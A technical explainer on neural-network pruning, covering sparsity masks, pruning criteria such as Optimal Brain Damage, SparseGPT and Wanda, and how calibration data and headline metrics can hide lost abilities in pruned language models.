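# Neural-network pruning and its hidden costs: what can be lost when benchmark accuracy is kept

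## Pruning and the claim that accuracy is unchanged

Neural-network pruning removes parts of a trained neural network to make it smaller, faster or cheaper to run. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights and adds up the products. To train the network, an algorithm repeatedly runs examples through it, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Trained networks tend to have more weights than their task requires, so pruning can remove some of them.

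Engineers usually accept a pruned network if its score on one headline metric stays close to that of the unpruned network, or parent model. Pruning works very well by that standard. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 300 papers and concluded that the methods available at the time could shrink a model by a factor of 10 to 100 without significant loss of accuracy.

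Two other ways of compressing a network often appear alongside pruning. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Distillation trains a separate, smaller network to imitate the outputs of the larger one.

### Masks and sparsity

A pruned network amounts to the original weights with a stencil laid over them. Write the weights as a list $w_1, \dots, w_N$, and the stencil, or binary mask, as a list $m_1, \dots, m_N$ of ones and zeros. The pruned network then computes with

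$$\hat w_i = m_i w_i .$$

A one in the mask keeps the weight and a zero removes it, since a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum whatever its input. Sparsity is the share of weights removed:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i .$$

*WoodFisher* (2020) counts 25,502,912 prunable weights in ResNet-50, an image classifier that pruning researchers have used as a test bed for years. At 90% sparsity, about 23 million of these weights are set to zero and about 2.5 million remain. Going from 90% to 95% removes half of the remaining weights, so percentages in this range are easy to misread.

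The overall sparsity figure also averages over layers that may have lost very different shares of their weights. In the 90%-sparse ResNet-50 that *WoodFisher* describes, the first layer lost only about 45% of its weights, while some later layers lost more than 92%.

### Which kinds of pruning make a network faster

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as a neuron, a filter (a small grid of weights that an image network scans across a picture), an attention head or an entire layer. Unstructured pruning allows far more choice in what to remove, so it can reach higher sparsity. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, note that good unstructured methods easily reach 90% sparsity on a ResNet-50, whereas it is hard to exceed 50% with structured pruning without losing accuracy, even with extensive retraining.

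Structured pruning is better for speed than unstructured pruning. Removing whole filters leaves a smaller ordinary network, which any chip can run faster with ordinary software. Unstructured pruning leaves matrices of the original shape with zeros scattered through them, so the processor has to look up where the remaining weights are. *SparseDecoding* (2026) lists indirect memory access, limited parallelism and scheduling overhead as drawbacks.

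Semi-structured pruning is a compromise, usually using the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Because the pattern is regular, hardware can store the positions of the remaining weights in a few bits and skip the zeros. *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) lists NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's MTIA chips as supporting it. In theory, 2:4 pruning doubles the speed. Lee and colleagues timed the matrix multiplications of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on an NVIDIA B200 and found speedups of up to twofold when many inputs were processed together. With few inputs, the speedup was smaller, and the sparse version was sometimes slower than the dense one.

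Unstructured sparsity is starting to bring savings on ordinary hardware, contrary to a long-standing rule of thumb. On CPUs, *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports a roughly fourfold speedup for the language model Llama 2 7B at 90% sparsity, using a special inference engine. On GPUs, *MACKO* (Macko and Boža, 2025) reports a 1.2 to 1.5 times speedup and a 1.5 times memory saving at 50% sparsity. Its method multiplies a matrix by a single vector, which covers the case of one input at a time. For many inputs at once, *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the first method to beat dense multiplication at around 50% sparsity on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. All these gains depend on specialised software, so anyone pruning for speed needs to time the result on the chip and at the batch size they will use.

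### Train, prune, retrain, repeat

For image classifiers the standard procedure goes back to Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, use a typical modern form of it:

1. Train the full network to completion. This is the parent model.
2. Score every weight with a pruning criterion, of which the simplest is the weight's absolute size, and set the mask to zero for the lowest-scoring share.
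3. Train the surviving weights again, with the removed ones held at zero.
4. Go back to step 2 and remove a share of what is left. Stop when accuracy no longer recovers, or at a target sparsity.

Each pruning round removes a share of the remaining weights, so removing 20% ten times leaves $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$ of them, or about 89% sparsity.

Retraining (step 3) matters most. Han and colleagues found that AlexNet, an early image classifier, could lose about half its connections without retraining before accuracy suffered, and eight-ninths with repeated rounds of retraining. They also found it better to retrain from the surviving values than to reinitialize the pruned layers. Training AlexNet took 75 hours, and retraining the pruned version took 173. A later and faster variant, gradual pruning, removes the weights little by little during a single training run.

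The accuracy in step 4 is test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. For ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of these results, researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess, on 50,000 held-out images. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses.

Engineers therefore use the score both to grade the finished network and to decide when to stop pruning. Someone who follows the recipe to its limit keeps removing weights until test accuracy drops. If some other property of the network had worsened three rounds earlier, nothing in the loop would have detected it.

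### One-shot pruning of a finished language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The largest have hundreds of billions of weights, and few people who want to shrink one can afford to retrain it. The usual answer is one-shot pruning: a single pass over the finished model, with little or no training afterwards. Frantar and Alistarh showed that this works on models with more than 100 billion weights. Their procedure runs as follows:

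1. Draw a small sample of text, the calibration data. They used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens from a general web crawl, about 262,000 tokens in all.
2. Run the sample through the model up to the layer in question, to see what inputs that layer receives.
3. Choose weights to remove from the layer, and adjust the remaining ones so that its output on the sample stays as close as possible to the original output.
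4. Move on to the next layer, and carry on to the end of the model.

On OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, this takes about four hours on one GPU. Each layer has to reproduce its own old output on the sample, but no step checks whether the full model still answers questions correctly. The model also isn't retrained afterwards, so it has no chance to recover from a bad cut. One-shot methods therefore stay at modest sparsity, with 50 per cent a common target. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) reports that they rarely reach very high levels.

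The headline metric here is usually perplexity. Take a text of $T$ tokens and let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position $t$. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Frantar and Alistarh favour perplexity because it is stable and sensitive, whereas scores on individual question sets are noisy. In their results, OPT-175B pruned to the 2:4 pattern scored five points higher than the unpruned model on Lambada, but nearly five points lower on the harder half of ARC.

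Perplexity can also be used to compare pruning combined with quantization against quantization alone at the same size. Keeping half the weights at 4 bits each, plus a mask with one bit per position, takes an average of 3 bits per original weight. At that size, the combination reached a perplexity of 8.29 on OPT-175B, against 8.68 for quantizing every weight to 3 bits.

### Three decades of the accuracy claim

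The claim that a network can lose most of its weights without performing worse is older than deep learning. In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla wrote in *Optimal Brain Damage* that one could delete half or more of a network's weights and end up with a network "that works just as well, or better". Their main experiment used a network that recognized handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. They could remove up to about 1,500 of these, roughly 60%, and after retraining, the network's error on both training and test data stayed almost the same.

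The same paper contains an early warning that the measured effect of pruning can depend on the metric. Le Cun and colleagues removed the entire second-to-last layer from an older digit-recognition network with 10,000 parameters. The mean squared error, which training had minimised, rose tenfold on the training data and by half on new data, yet the share of test digits misclassified fell slightly. They took this as a sign that squared error was a poor objective for the task, which may well be right.

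Han and colleagues extended the claim to large image classifiers in 2015. They pruned AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million, and its top-1 error on ImageNet went from 42.78% to 42.77%. VGG-16 went from 138 million parameters to 10.3 million, and its error fell from 31.50% to 31.34%. Most of the weights in both networks were in a few very large layers near the output, and pruning removed the most from those layers.

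ResNet-50 is a leaner design and a harder test of pruning. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, trained thousands of sparse models, one of which reached 76.52% top-1 accuracy at 80% sparsity, against 76.69% for the unpruned network. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) gives that study's figures for 90% sparsity. Accuracy was 73.9% with the normal length of training, a loss of just under three points, and 75.2% with 50% more training, a loss of about 1.5 points.

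Training a small network from the start gives lower accuracy than pruning a large one. Evci and colleagues trained a dense network with as many weights as the 90%-sparse ResNet-50 has left, and it reached only 68.9% accuracy. Results like these are sound but limited in scope, and they made pruning attractive.

### What can change behind the same score

Test accuracy is an average, and very different models can have the same average. Suppose a network and its pruned copy both classify 76.7% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images correctly, so each gets 11,650 wrong. Both models could be wrong on the same images. If their errors don't overlap, exactly one model is right on 23,300 images, nearly half the set. Real pairs lie somewhere between these extremes, and the only way to find out where is to compare the models' predictions image by image.

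The score also doesn't measure how well the model handles inputs unlike those in the test set. Test images normally come from the same source as the training images, but a deployed model may receive images taken in fog or with a cheaper camera. This difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift. Ordinary test sets also leave out adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to cause an error, often by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. For a language model, perplexity on a standard text barely measures some abilities, such as working through a long calculation or refusing a dangerous request.

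In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked what can change for individual images and classes while a model's headline metric stays the same. Liebenwein and colleagues asked whether test accuracy alone is enough to decide when to stop pruning. They measured a network's "prune potential", which is how far it can be pruned before its performance drops on a given kind of data.

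Much of the discussion conflates pruning that leaves the headline metric unchanged with pruning that lowers it by a few points, a loss somebody has judged acceptable. The figures below include both cases.

| Model | Pruning | Headline metric | Parent | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Hooker and colleagues) | 30% | top-1 accuracy | 76.68% | 76.46% |
| | 50% | top-1 accuracy | 76.68% | 75.87% |
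| | 70% | top-1 accuracy | 76.68% | 75.02% |
| | 90% | top-1 accuracy | 76.68% | 72.60% |
| OPT-175B (Frantar and Alistarh) | 50% | perplexity | 8.35 | 8.21 |
| | 2:4 | perplexity | 8.35 | 8.74 |
| OPT-125M (Frantar and Alistarh) | 50% | perplexity | 27.66 | 36.85 |

At 30% sparsity, the ResNet-50 has kept its accuracy for most purposes, so any damage found elsewhere is not visible in its overall accuracy. At 90%, it has lost four points, so if it now does worse on some class of images, part of that drop is the general decline. To show a hidden cost, a study must find that the class lost more accuracy than the model as a whole. Hooker and colleagues allow for this by subtracting each model's overall accuracy from its accuracy on a class before they compare pruned networks with unpruned ones, but some studies don't make this adjustment.

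Sparsity alone does not determine how much accuracy a model loses. Gale and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 to 80% sparsity and lost 0.17 points, while Hooker and colleagues' networks lost an average of 0.81 points at only 50%. Gale and colleagues had trained for longer and left the first layer unpruned, so how a model is trained and pruned matters as much as how much is removed.

The choice of metric matters too. Pruning OPT-175B to the 2:4 pattern raised perplexity by only 0.39 points, which looks small. Lee and colleagues applied the same method and pattern to the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B, and its score fell from 65.49 to 53.71 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 60.19 to 43.05 on a programming benchmark. Because the models differ, these results do not prove that a small rise in perplexity can accompany losses this large. Showing that would require measuring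 both perplexity and benchmark scores on the same pruned model.

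## How pruning methods choose which weights to remove

Ideally, a pruning criterion would score each weight by how much its removal increases the network's error. Measuring this directly means deleting one weight, running the network again, recording the rise in error, and restoring the weight before trying the next. Le Cun and colleagues called this rise the weight's "saliency", but judged it far too laborious to measure directly, even on a network of 2,578 parameters. A ResNet-50 would need 25.5 million test runs, which would only show the effect of deleting weights one at a time. If two weights carry the same information, the network may tolerate losing either one but not both.

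Practical criteria are therefore estimates. They differ in which error they estimate, and in what they ignore to keep the calculation affordable.

### Weight magnitude

The simplest score is the weight's absolute size:

$$s_i = |w_i| .$$

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, which requires no data and almost no computation. A weight's magnitude would be a good estimate of the damage from removing it if the error were equally sensitive to a change in any weight. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, argue that this hidden assumption is false, because a small weight can be essential if the error is highly sensitive to it.

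How much the choice of weights matters depends on whether the network is retrained after pruning. Han and colleagues removed the smallest weights from AlexNet without losing accuracy, but they retrained it after each round. When Frantar and Alistarh applied the same rule to OPT-175B without retraining, the model kept its accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%.

### Second-order scores

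Le Cun and colleagues replaced size with an estimate of the error increase. Suppose the weights change by small amounts $\delta w_i$. The error $E$ then changes by approximately

$$\delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \tfrac12 \sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j .$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the error along weight $i$, and $h_{ii}$ is the error's curvature along that weight, or how quickly the error climbs as the weight moves from its present value. The terms $h_{ij}$ describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on changes to another. All the $h$ terms are second derivatives, and together they form the Hessian matrix, $H$.

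Optimal Brain Damage keeps only the middle sum. Training has supposedly reached a minimum, where all slopes are zero, so the first sum vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues dropped the last sum by assuming that the effects of separate deletions simply add up. They also ignored all higher-order terms. Deleting weight $k$ means changing it by $-w_k$, which gives the score

$$s_k = \tfrac12\, h_{kk}\, w_k^2 .$$

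In "Optimal Brain Damage", deleting a digit recognizer's weights in order of predicted error increase, smallest first, raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude. The predicted increase matched the actual one for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, the terms left out of the prediction became too large to ignore.

Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, puts the pair terms back. It also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing one. The score and the adjustment are

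$$s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}, \qquad \delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\, H^{-1} e_q ,$$

where $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is the diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian that belongs to weight $q$, and $e_q$ is a vector with a one in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere.

For example, suppose two weights both equal 1 and their inputs carry nearly the same signal, so that $h_{11} = h_{22} = 1$ and $h_{12} = 0.9$. Optimal Brain Damage estimates that deleting either weight would increase the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates an increase of only 0.095, because the remaining weight can rise from 1 to 1.9 and replace most of the deleted weight's contribution.

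Hassibi and Stork tested the methods on a nine-weight network that computes exclusive-or. Only their own method chose a correct weight to delete from every starting point that they tried. In one example, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight that the network needed, and no retraining could restore its function. Hassibi and Stork called it wishful thinking to expect retraining to repair many such mistakes. Han and colleagues' later success with magnitude pruning suggests that large networks can recover from far more of these mistakes than a nine-weight network can.

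Second-order scores are hard to compute for large networks because a full Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. That is about 6.5 million entries for Le Cun and colleagues' network and about 650 trillion for a ResNet-50, so later methods approximate the Hessian or split it up.

A family of scores that takes less compute multiplies each weight by its gradient, the slope $g_i$. These scores can still be useful after training because single examples or batches have nonzero gradients even when the average over the data is near zero. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares three scores on Llama-3.2-3B at 70% sparsity, using a standard Wikipedia text. Multiplying by the average absolute gradient gave a perplexity of 17.12, and magnitude alone gave 22.87. Averaging the signed gradients first, so that positive and negative values cancel, gave 32.25.

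### SparseGPT and the reconstruction of single layers

SparseGPT, Frantar and Alistarh's method, makes Optimal Brain Surgeon affordable by changing the objective. Instead of the error of the whole network, it considers how far one layer's output moves. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $X$ holds the inputs that reach it from the calibration data, the method looks for a sparse matrix $\hat W$ that keeps

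$$\lVert W X - \hat W X \rVert_2^2$$

as small as possible. This quantity is exactly quadratic in the weights, so for a single deletion the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas are no longer approximations. The Hessian becomes $H = XX^\top$, which depends only on the layer's inputs. Dropping a constant factor, removing weight $m$ from a row costs

$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}} .$$

One difficulty remains. Each row of the matrix loses different weights, and an exact solution would need a separate matrix inversion for every row. SparseGPT gets round this by working through the columns in a fixed order and adjusting only the weights that lie further to the right. All rows can then share one sequence of inverses. For a layer, the procedure is:

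1. Compute $H$ from the calibration inputs, with a small constant added to its diagonal to keep the inversion stable.
2. Take the next 128 columns, score their weights by $\varepsilon_m$, and mark the lowest-scoring share for removal.
3. Go through these columns one by one. Set the marked weights to zero and adjust the weights to their right to compensate.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the adjusted weights until no columns are left.

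Choosing which weights to remove across 128 columns at once lets a column with an important input keep more weights than it would under an equal split. The method's computation grows with the cube of the layer's width, compared with the fourth power for the exact solution.

### Wanda, and an example with two weights

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced an even cheaper method called Wanda. The score of the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is

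$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2 ,$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the norm of input $j$ over the calibration data: the square root of the sum of its squared values. Wanda needs one forward pass through the model and leaves the surviving weights as they were.

Wanda's score follows from SparseGPT's. Ignoring the off-diagonal entries of $XX^\top$ reduces $[H^{-1}]_{jj}$ to $1/\lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$ and makes $\varepsilon$ the square of Wanda's score. Sun and colleagues therefore describe Wanda as Optimal Brain Damage applied to each neuron separately, with the neuron's output as the objective.

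Input size matters so much in language models because a few of their internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest, and the models depend on them. Small weights attached to these features are exactly what magnitude pruning throws away. At 50% sparsity, Sun and colleagues measured average accuracy on seven tasks:

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
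| LLaMA 7B | 59.99% | 46.94% | 54.94% | 54.21% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 67.08% | 60.93% | 67.28% | 67.03% |

Suppose a neuron has two inputs and one of its weights must be removed. Weight A is 0.5, and its input has a norm of 0.2 on the calibration text. Weight B is 0.1, and its input has a norm of 5.

| | Weight | Input norm, calibration text | Magnitude score | Wanda score | A's score on rare inputs (norm 10) |
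|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.50 | – |

Magnitude pruning removes B, and Wanda removes A. Wanda's choice is better on the calibration text because deleting A shifts the neuron's output by 0.10, while deleting B would shift it by 0.50.

But suppose that on certain rare inputs, perhaps text in a language missing from the calibration sample, A's input has a norm of 10. A's score on those inputs would have been 5.0, so Wanda has removed the weight they depend on. The score Wanda used could not reflect this, because its norm was computed from other text.

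Adding those inputs to the sample would have kept A, even though they are rare. Norms combine by their squares, so A's norm would have risen from 0.2 to $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 10^2} \approx 10$. The choice of calibration data can thus determine which weights are removed. SparseGPT has the same weakness, since it computes both its scores and its adjustments from the sample.

Magnitude keeps A here, but only by luck. If the rare inputs had depended on B instead, magnitude would have made the mistake.

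### Ranking across the whole network or within a layer

Which weights a pruning method removes depends on their scores and on which weights are ranked together. A global ranking compares all weights in the network and removes the lowest-scoring ones, regardless of layer. A per-layer ranking compares weights within each layer and removes a set share from each. Liebenwein and colleagues ranked individual weights globally but ranked filters within each layer.

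Global ranking lets a layer with many spare weights lose more than a layer with few. It can also remove every weight in a layer. If the network has no path around that layer, its output no longer depends on its input. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, studied this failure, known as layer collapse, in networks pruned before training. They proved that for scores of the form weight times gradient, in common types of network, every layer has the same total score, so weights in larger layers score lower on average.

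If a network has one layer of 100 weights and another of 10,000, and each layer's total score is 1, spread evenly, then every weight in the small layer scores 0.01 and every weight in the large one scores 0.0001. At 99% sparsity, 101 weights remain. A global ranking keeps all 100 weights in the small layer and only one in the large layer. Removing two more weights empties the large layer and leaves 99 useless weights in the small one.

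Ranking weights within each layer instead makes the small layer the bottleneck. Pruning 99% of the weights this way leaves 100 in the large layer and one in the small layer. Tanaka and colleagues observed the same pattern with random pruning, which removes the same fraction of weights from every layer and so empties the smallest layer first.

Pruning in rounds reduces the danger of emptying a whole layer. As a large layer shrinks, fewer weights share its total score, so each remaining weight tends to score higher in the next round. With magnitude scores, rounds help only if the network trains between them. Otherwise the weights don't change, and ten small cuts remove the same weights as one large cut. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a block's input around it, so the signal can still get through if the block is emptied.

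Pruning methods for language models usually rank weights within each layer, partly out of necessity. SparseGPT and Wanda measure damage to a layer's own output, and an error of a given size may matter much more in one layer than in another. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that such scores give no basis for comparing layers. Wanda also removes the same share of weights from each output neuron. Sun and colleagues found this consistently better than ranking across the whole layer for language models, but saw no such benefit in image classifiers.

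Jang and colleagues returned to a global ranking with a version of the Optimal Brain Damage score,

$$s_i = \tfrac12\, \hat v_i\, w_i^2 ,$$

where $\hat v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient. The standard training algorithm, Adam, already keeps this figure, so it costs nothing extra. Pruning LLaMA-2 7B gradually to 95% sparsity, with training throughout, they reached a perplexity of 13.48, against 5.47 for the parent. SparseGPT followed by the same amount of training reached 18.75. The two procedures differ in schedule as well as in score and ranking, so the gap is not evidence for global ranking alone.

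### Scores for filters, neurons, heads, layers and experts

Structured pruning needs one score for each whole unit, and some scores use only the unit's weights. One of the methods in Liebenwein and colleagues' study scores a filter by the sum of its absolute weights, $\lVert W_{:j} \rVert_1$. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) scores an attention head by the norm of its query weights, $\lVert W_Q \rVert_2$, and ranks all the model's heads together.

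Scores based only on weights are risky for pruning whole neurons, because each mistake removes hundreds or thousands of weights. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) tested four such scores on the feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.2-1B. Removing just 10% of the neurons with any of three scores, including the ordinary norm, raised perplexity on one text set by two to three orders of magnitude. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) found that magnitude and gradient scores performed about equally well when little was removed, but at 50% sparsity a gradient-based score preserved 89.7% of Mistral-7B's original performance, compared with 78.9% for magnitude.

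Other methods score a unit by what it does on calibration data. In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) score a neuron by the squared norm of its output, $\lVert z_i \rVert_2^2$, and then refit the remaining weights. They test attention heads directly, by removing a head, or a group of heads that share stored values, and measuring how much perplexity rises.

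For a whole layer, a popular score compares the vector $x$ that enters it with the vector $y$ that leaves it, averaged over many tokens:

$$s = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert} .$$

A layer that barely changes the direction of its input vector scores near zero on measures based on cosine similarity, so it looks dispensable. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing the lowest-scoring layer can reduce accuracy from perfect to zero. The proof uses constructed models in which that layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify.

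Layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, had a low importance score, yet removing it cut average accuracy across ten datasets by 66%. Hinostroza and colleagues prefer to remove each layer in turn and measure the loss of accuracy, which is feasible when a model has only a few dozen layers. The measured loss depends on the task. Removing block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and about 1% on a set of programming problems.

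Even measuring the effect of each removal directly misses interactions between removals. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that layers 27 and 10 of a language model did the least harm when removed singly, but that removing 10 and 11 together gave a slightly lower perplexity than removing 27 and 10 together (15.43 versus 15.45). The difference is tiny, but such errors can build up as more layers are removed.

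Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CoCurve*, report a more worrying comparison. They removed 30% of the parameters of Mistral-Small-24B as whole heads and groups of neurons, without retraining. Random choice left an average score of 47.8% on 12 tasks. Magnitude left 44.7%, a structured version of Wanda 44.4%, and FLAP, another activation-based method, 30.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B at 20%, all three beat random choice, so the failure is not universal. Gong and colleagues' own method re-scores each unit according to what has already gone:

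$$\tfrac12 H_{uu} + \lambda \sum_{v \in S} H_{uv} .$$

The first term is the damage from removing unit $u$ alone. The sum adds the interactions between $u$ and the set $S$ of units already removed, scaled by $\lambda$. This method reached 52.9% on the 24B model.

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts: a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. *REAP the Experts* (2025) proposes removing the experts that contribute least to their layer's output. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) gives the score of expert $j$ as

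$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\, \lVert E_j(x) \rVert_2 ,$$

where $X_j$ is the set of calibration tokens that the router sent to the expert, $E_j(x)$ is the expert's output, and $g_j(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. Because this is an average over the expert's own tokens, a specialist that few tokens reach can still score highly. An expert that no calibration token reaches has nothing to average.

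### Learned scores

Instead of computing scores from a formula, one can train them. In a typical version, the mask values $m_i$ may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and training adjusts them along with the weights to minimise

$$E(m \odot w) + \lambda \sum_i m_i ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping a weight. Weights that don't earn their price drift towards zero and go. Movement pruning, a related method, keeps the weights that fine-tuning is pushing away from zero, whatever their size.

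Learning the scores requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the error than using the formulas, and it can account for interactions between weights. According to *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), learned scores produce better sub-networks but require fine-tuning, which rules them out for many large models. Researchers can also choose the objective. For example, if they want robustness, they can learn the scores on adversarial images.

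### Which criteria are in use now

In research on language models, one-shot pruning with layer-by-layer scores has dominated since SparseGPT and Wanda, as Jang and colleagues describe. They show that the differences between these scores shrink sharply if the model is trained afterwards. At 70% sparsity on LLaMA-2 7B:

| Criterion | Perplexity without retraining | Perplexity after retraining |
|---|---|---|
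| Magnitude | about 44,000 | 7.72 |
| Wanda | 69.91 | 8.06 |
| SparseGPT | 26.02 | 7.74 |

The worst criterion in the middle column finishes level with the best. This doesn't always happen. On Qwen-3 4B at 95%, magnitude ended at 41.11 after retraining and SparseGPT at 29.18. Still, someone who can retrain the model has less reason to worry about the choice of criterion.

Developers who prune models for release tend to remove whole structures and then train the smaller model to imitate the original. They mostly choose what to remove using activation scores, which need only forward passes. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral pruned a 24-billion-parameter model into models of 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters. Mistral ranked layers by how much each one enlarges its input, measured as the average ratio of output norm to input norm. It ranked feed-forward neurons by their average absolute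 activation. To shorten the vectors that pass between layers, it used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most, and dropped the others.

*UltraBERT* (2026) uses similar activation scores to shrink a text encoder from 1.3 billion parameters to 380 million and then 150 million. According to *Prune, Don't Merge*, the REAP score for mixtures of experts is now part of llm-compressor, a software library from Red Hat AI and the vLLM project.

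### What a criterion protects

Each of these criteria estimates damage to some objective on some data:

| Criterion | Objective | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Damage, Optimal Brain Surgeon | training error | training data |
| SparseGPT, Wanda | output of one layer or neuron | calibration data |
| Cosine score for layers | direction of the vectors passing through | calibration data |
| Removal and re-testing | perplexity or task accuracy | the test text or task |
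| Learned scores | training or fine-tuning error | training or fine-tuning data |

None of these methods directly protects anything outside its row. If refusing dangerous requests contributes nothing to the objective on the chosen data, the weights responsible for refusal are kept only if they also support something that does contribute.

Magnitude pruning uses no data when it picks which weights to remove, but it still depends on training, which determined the weights' sizes. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight tends to stay large only if the training examples keep pushing it back up. A pattern that appears in one example out of 10,000 provides few of these pushes. A weight's magnitude therefore reflects the training objective and the training data, but only roughly, because it doesn't measure how strongly the error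 responds to changes in that weight.

Retraining the pruned model then optimizes an objective directly. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, magnitude pruning left the model useless, with a perplexity of about 44,000, and retraining lowered the perplexity to 7.72. Which abilities the model recovered depended heavily on the retraining objective.

An ability that no pruning criterion measures may still survive, because weights serve many purposes at once and it may share them with an ability that is measured. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found that rarely used features survive better than common ones. They studied three language models of one to two billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into features. In Llama 3.2 1B, pruned by Wanda to 30%, they could still find 95.7% of the rarest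 fifth of features but only 56.5% of the most common fifth. They suggest that common features are easier to disturb because they depend on heavily shared weights.

This is evidence against a simple rule that pruning always damages rare things first. It is weaker evidence about inputs like those in the two-weight example, because Borobia and colleagues drew the calibration text and the text for finding features from the same collection of educational web pages. Their rare features were therefore rare in the sample but not missing from it. Whether a feature survived pruning also did not predict how much it affected the model's output.

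## How calibration data decide which abilities survive

SparseGPT and Wanda use calibration data to score weights, so the choice of data influences which weights survive. The usual calibration set has 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the size Frantar and Alistarh used. The text normally comes from C4, a cleaned-up crawl of English web pages. Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024) noted in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* that all the leading pruning methods for language models used C4. They found that C4 reliably produces sound sparse models but isn't the best choice, even among pretraining corpora.

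Adding more calibration text of the same kind helps only a little, and changing the kind of text can matter far more. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) describes pruning Llama-3.2-1B to 50% sparsity with different numbers of sequences from C4. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 15.5 with 32 sequences to 14.6 with 64, 14.2 with 128 and 13.8 with 256.

### Different text, same pruning method

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, compared 15 public text sources, plus some mixtures, on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the size of the calibration set and the settings of each pruning method fixed. They then grouped their benchmarks into four abilities and divided each pruned model's score by its parent's, so that 100% means no loss. With SparseGPT at 60% sparsity, LLaMA-3.1-8B retained the following:

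| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| MetaMath (maths problems) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Code-heavy mixture | 58.1% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
| Equal mixture of four kinds | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

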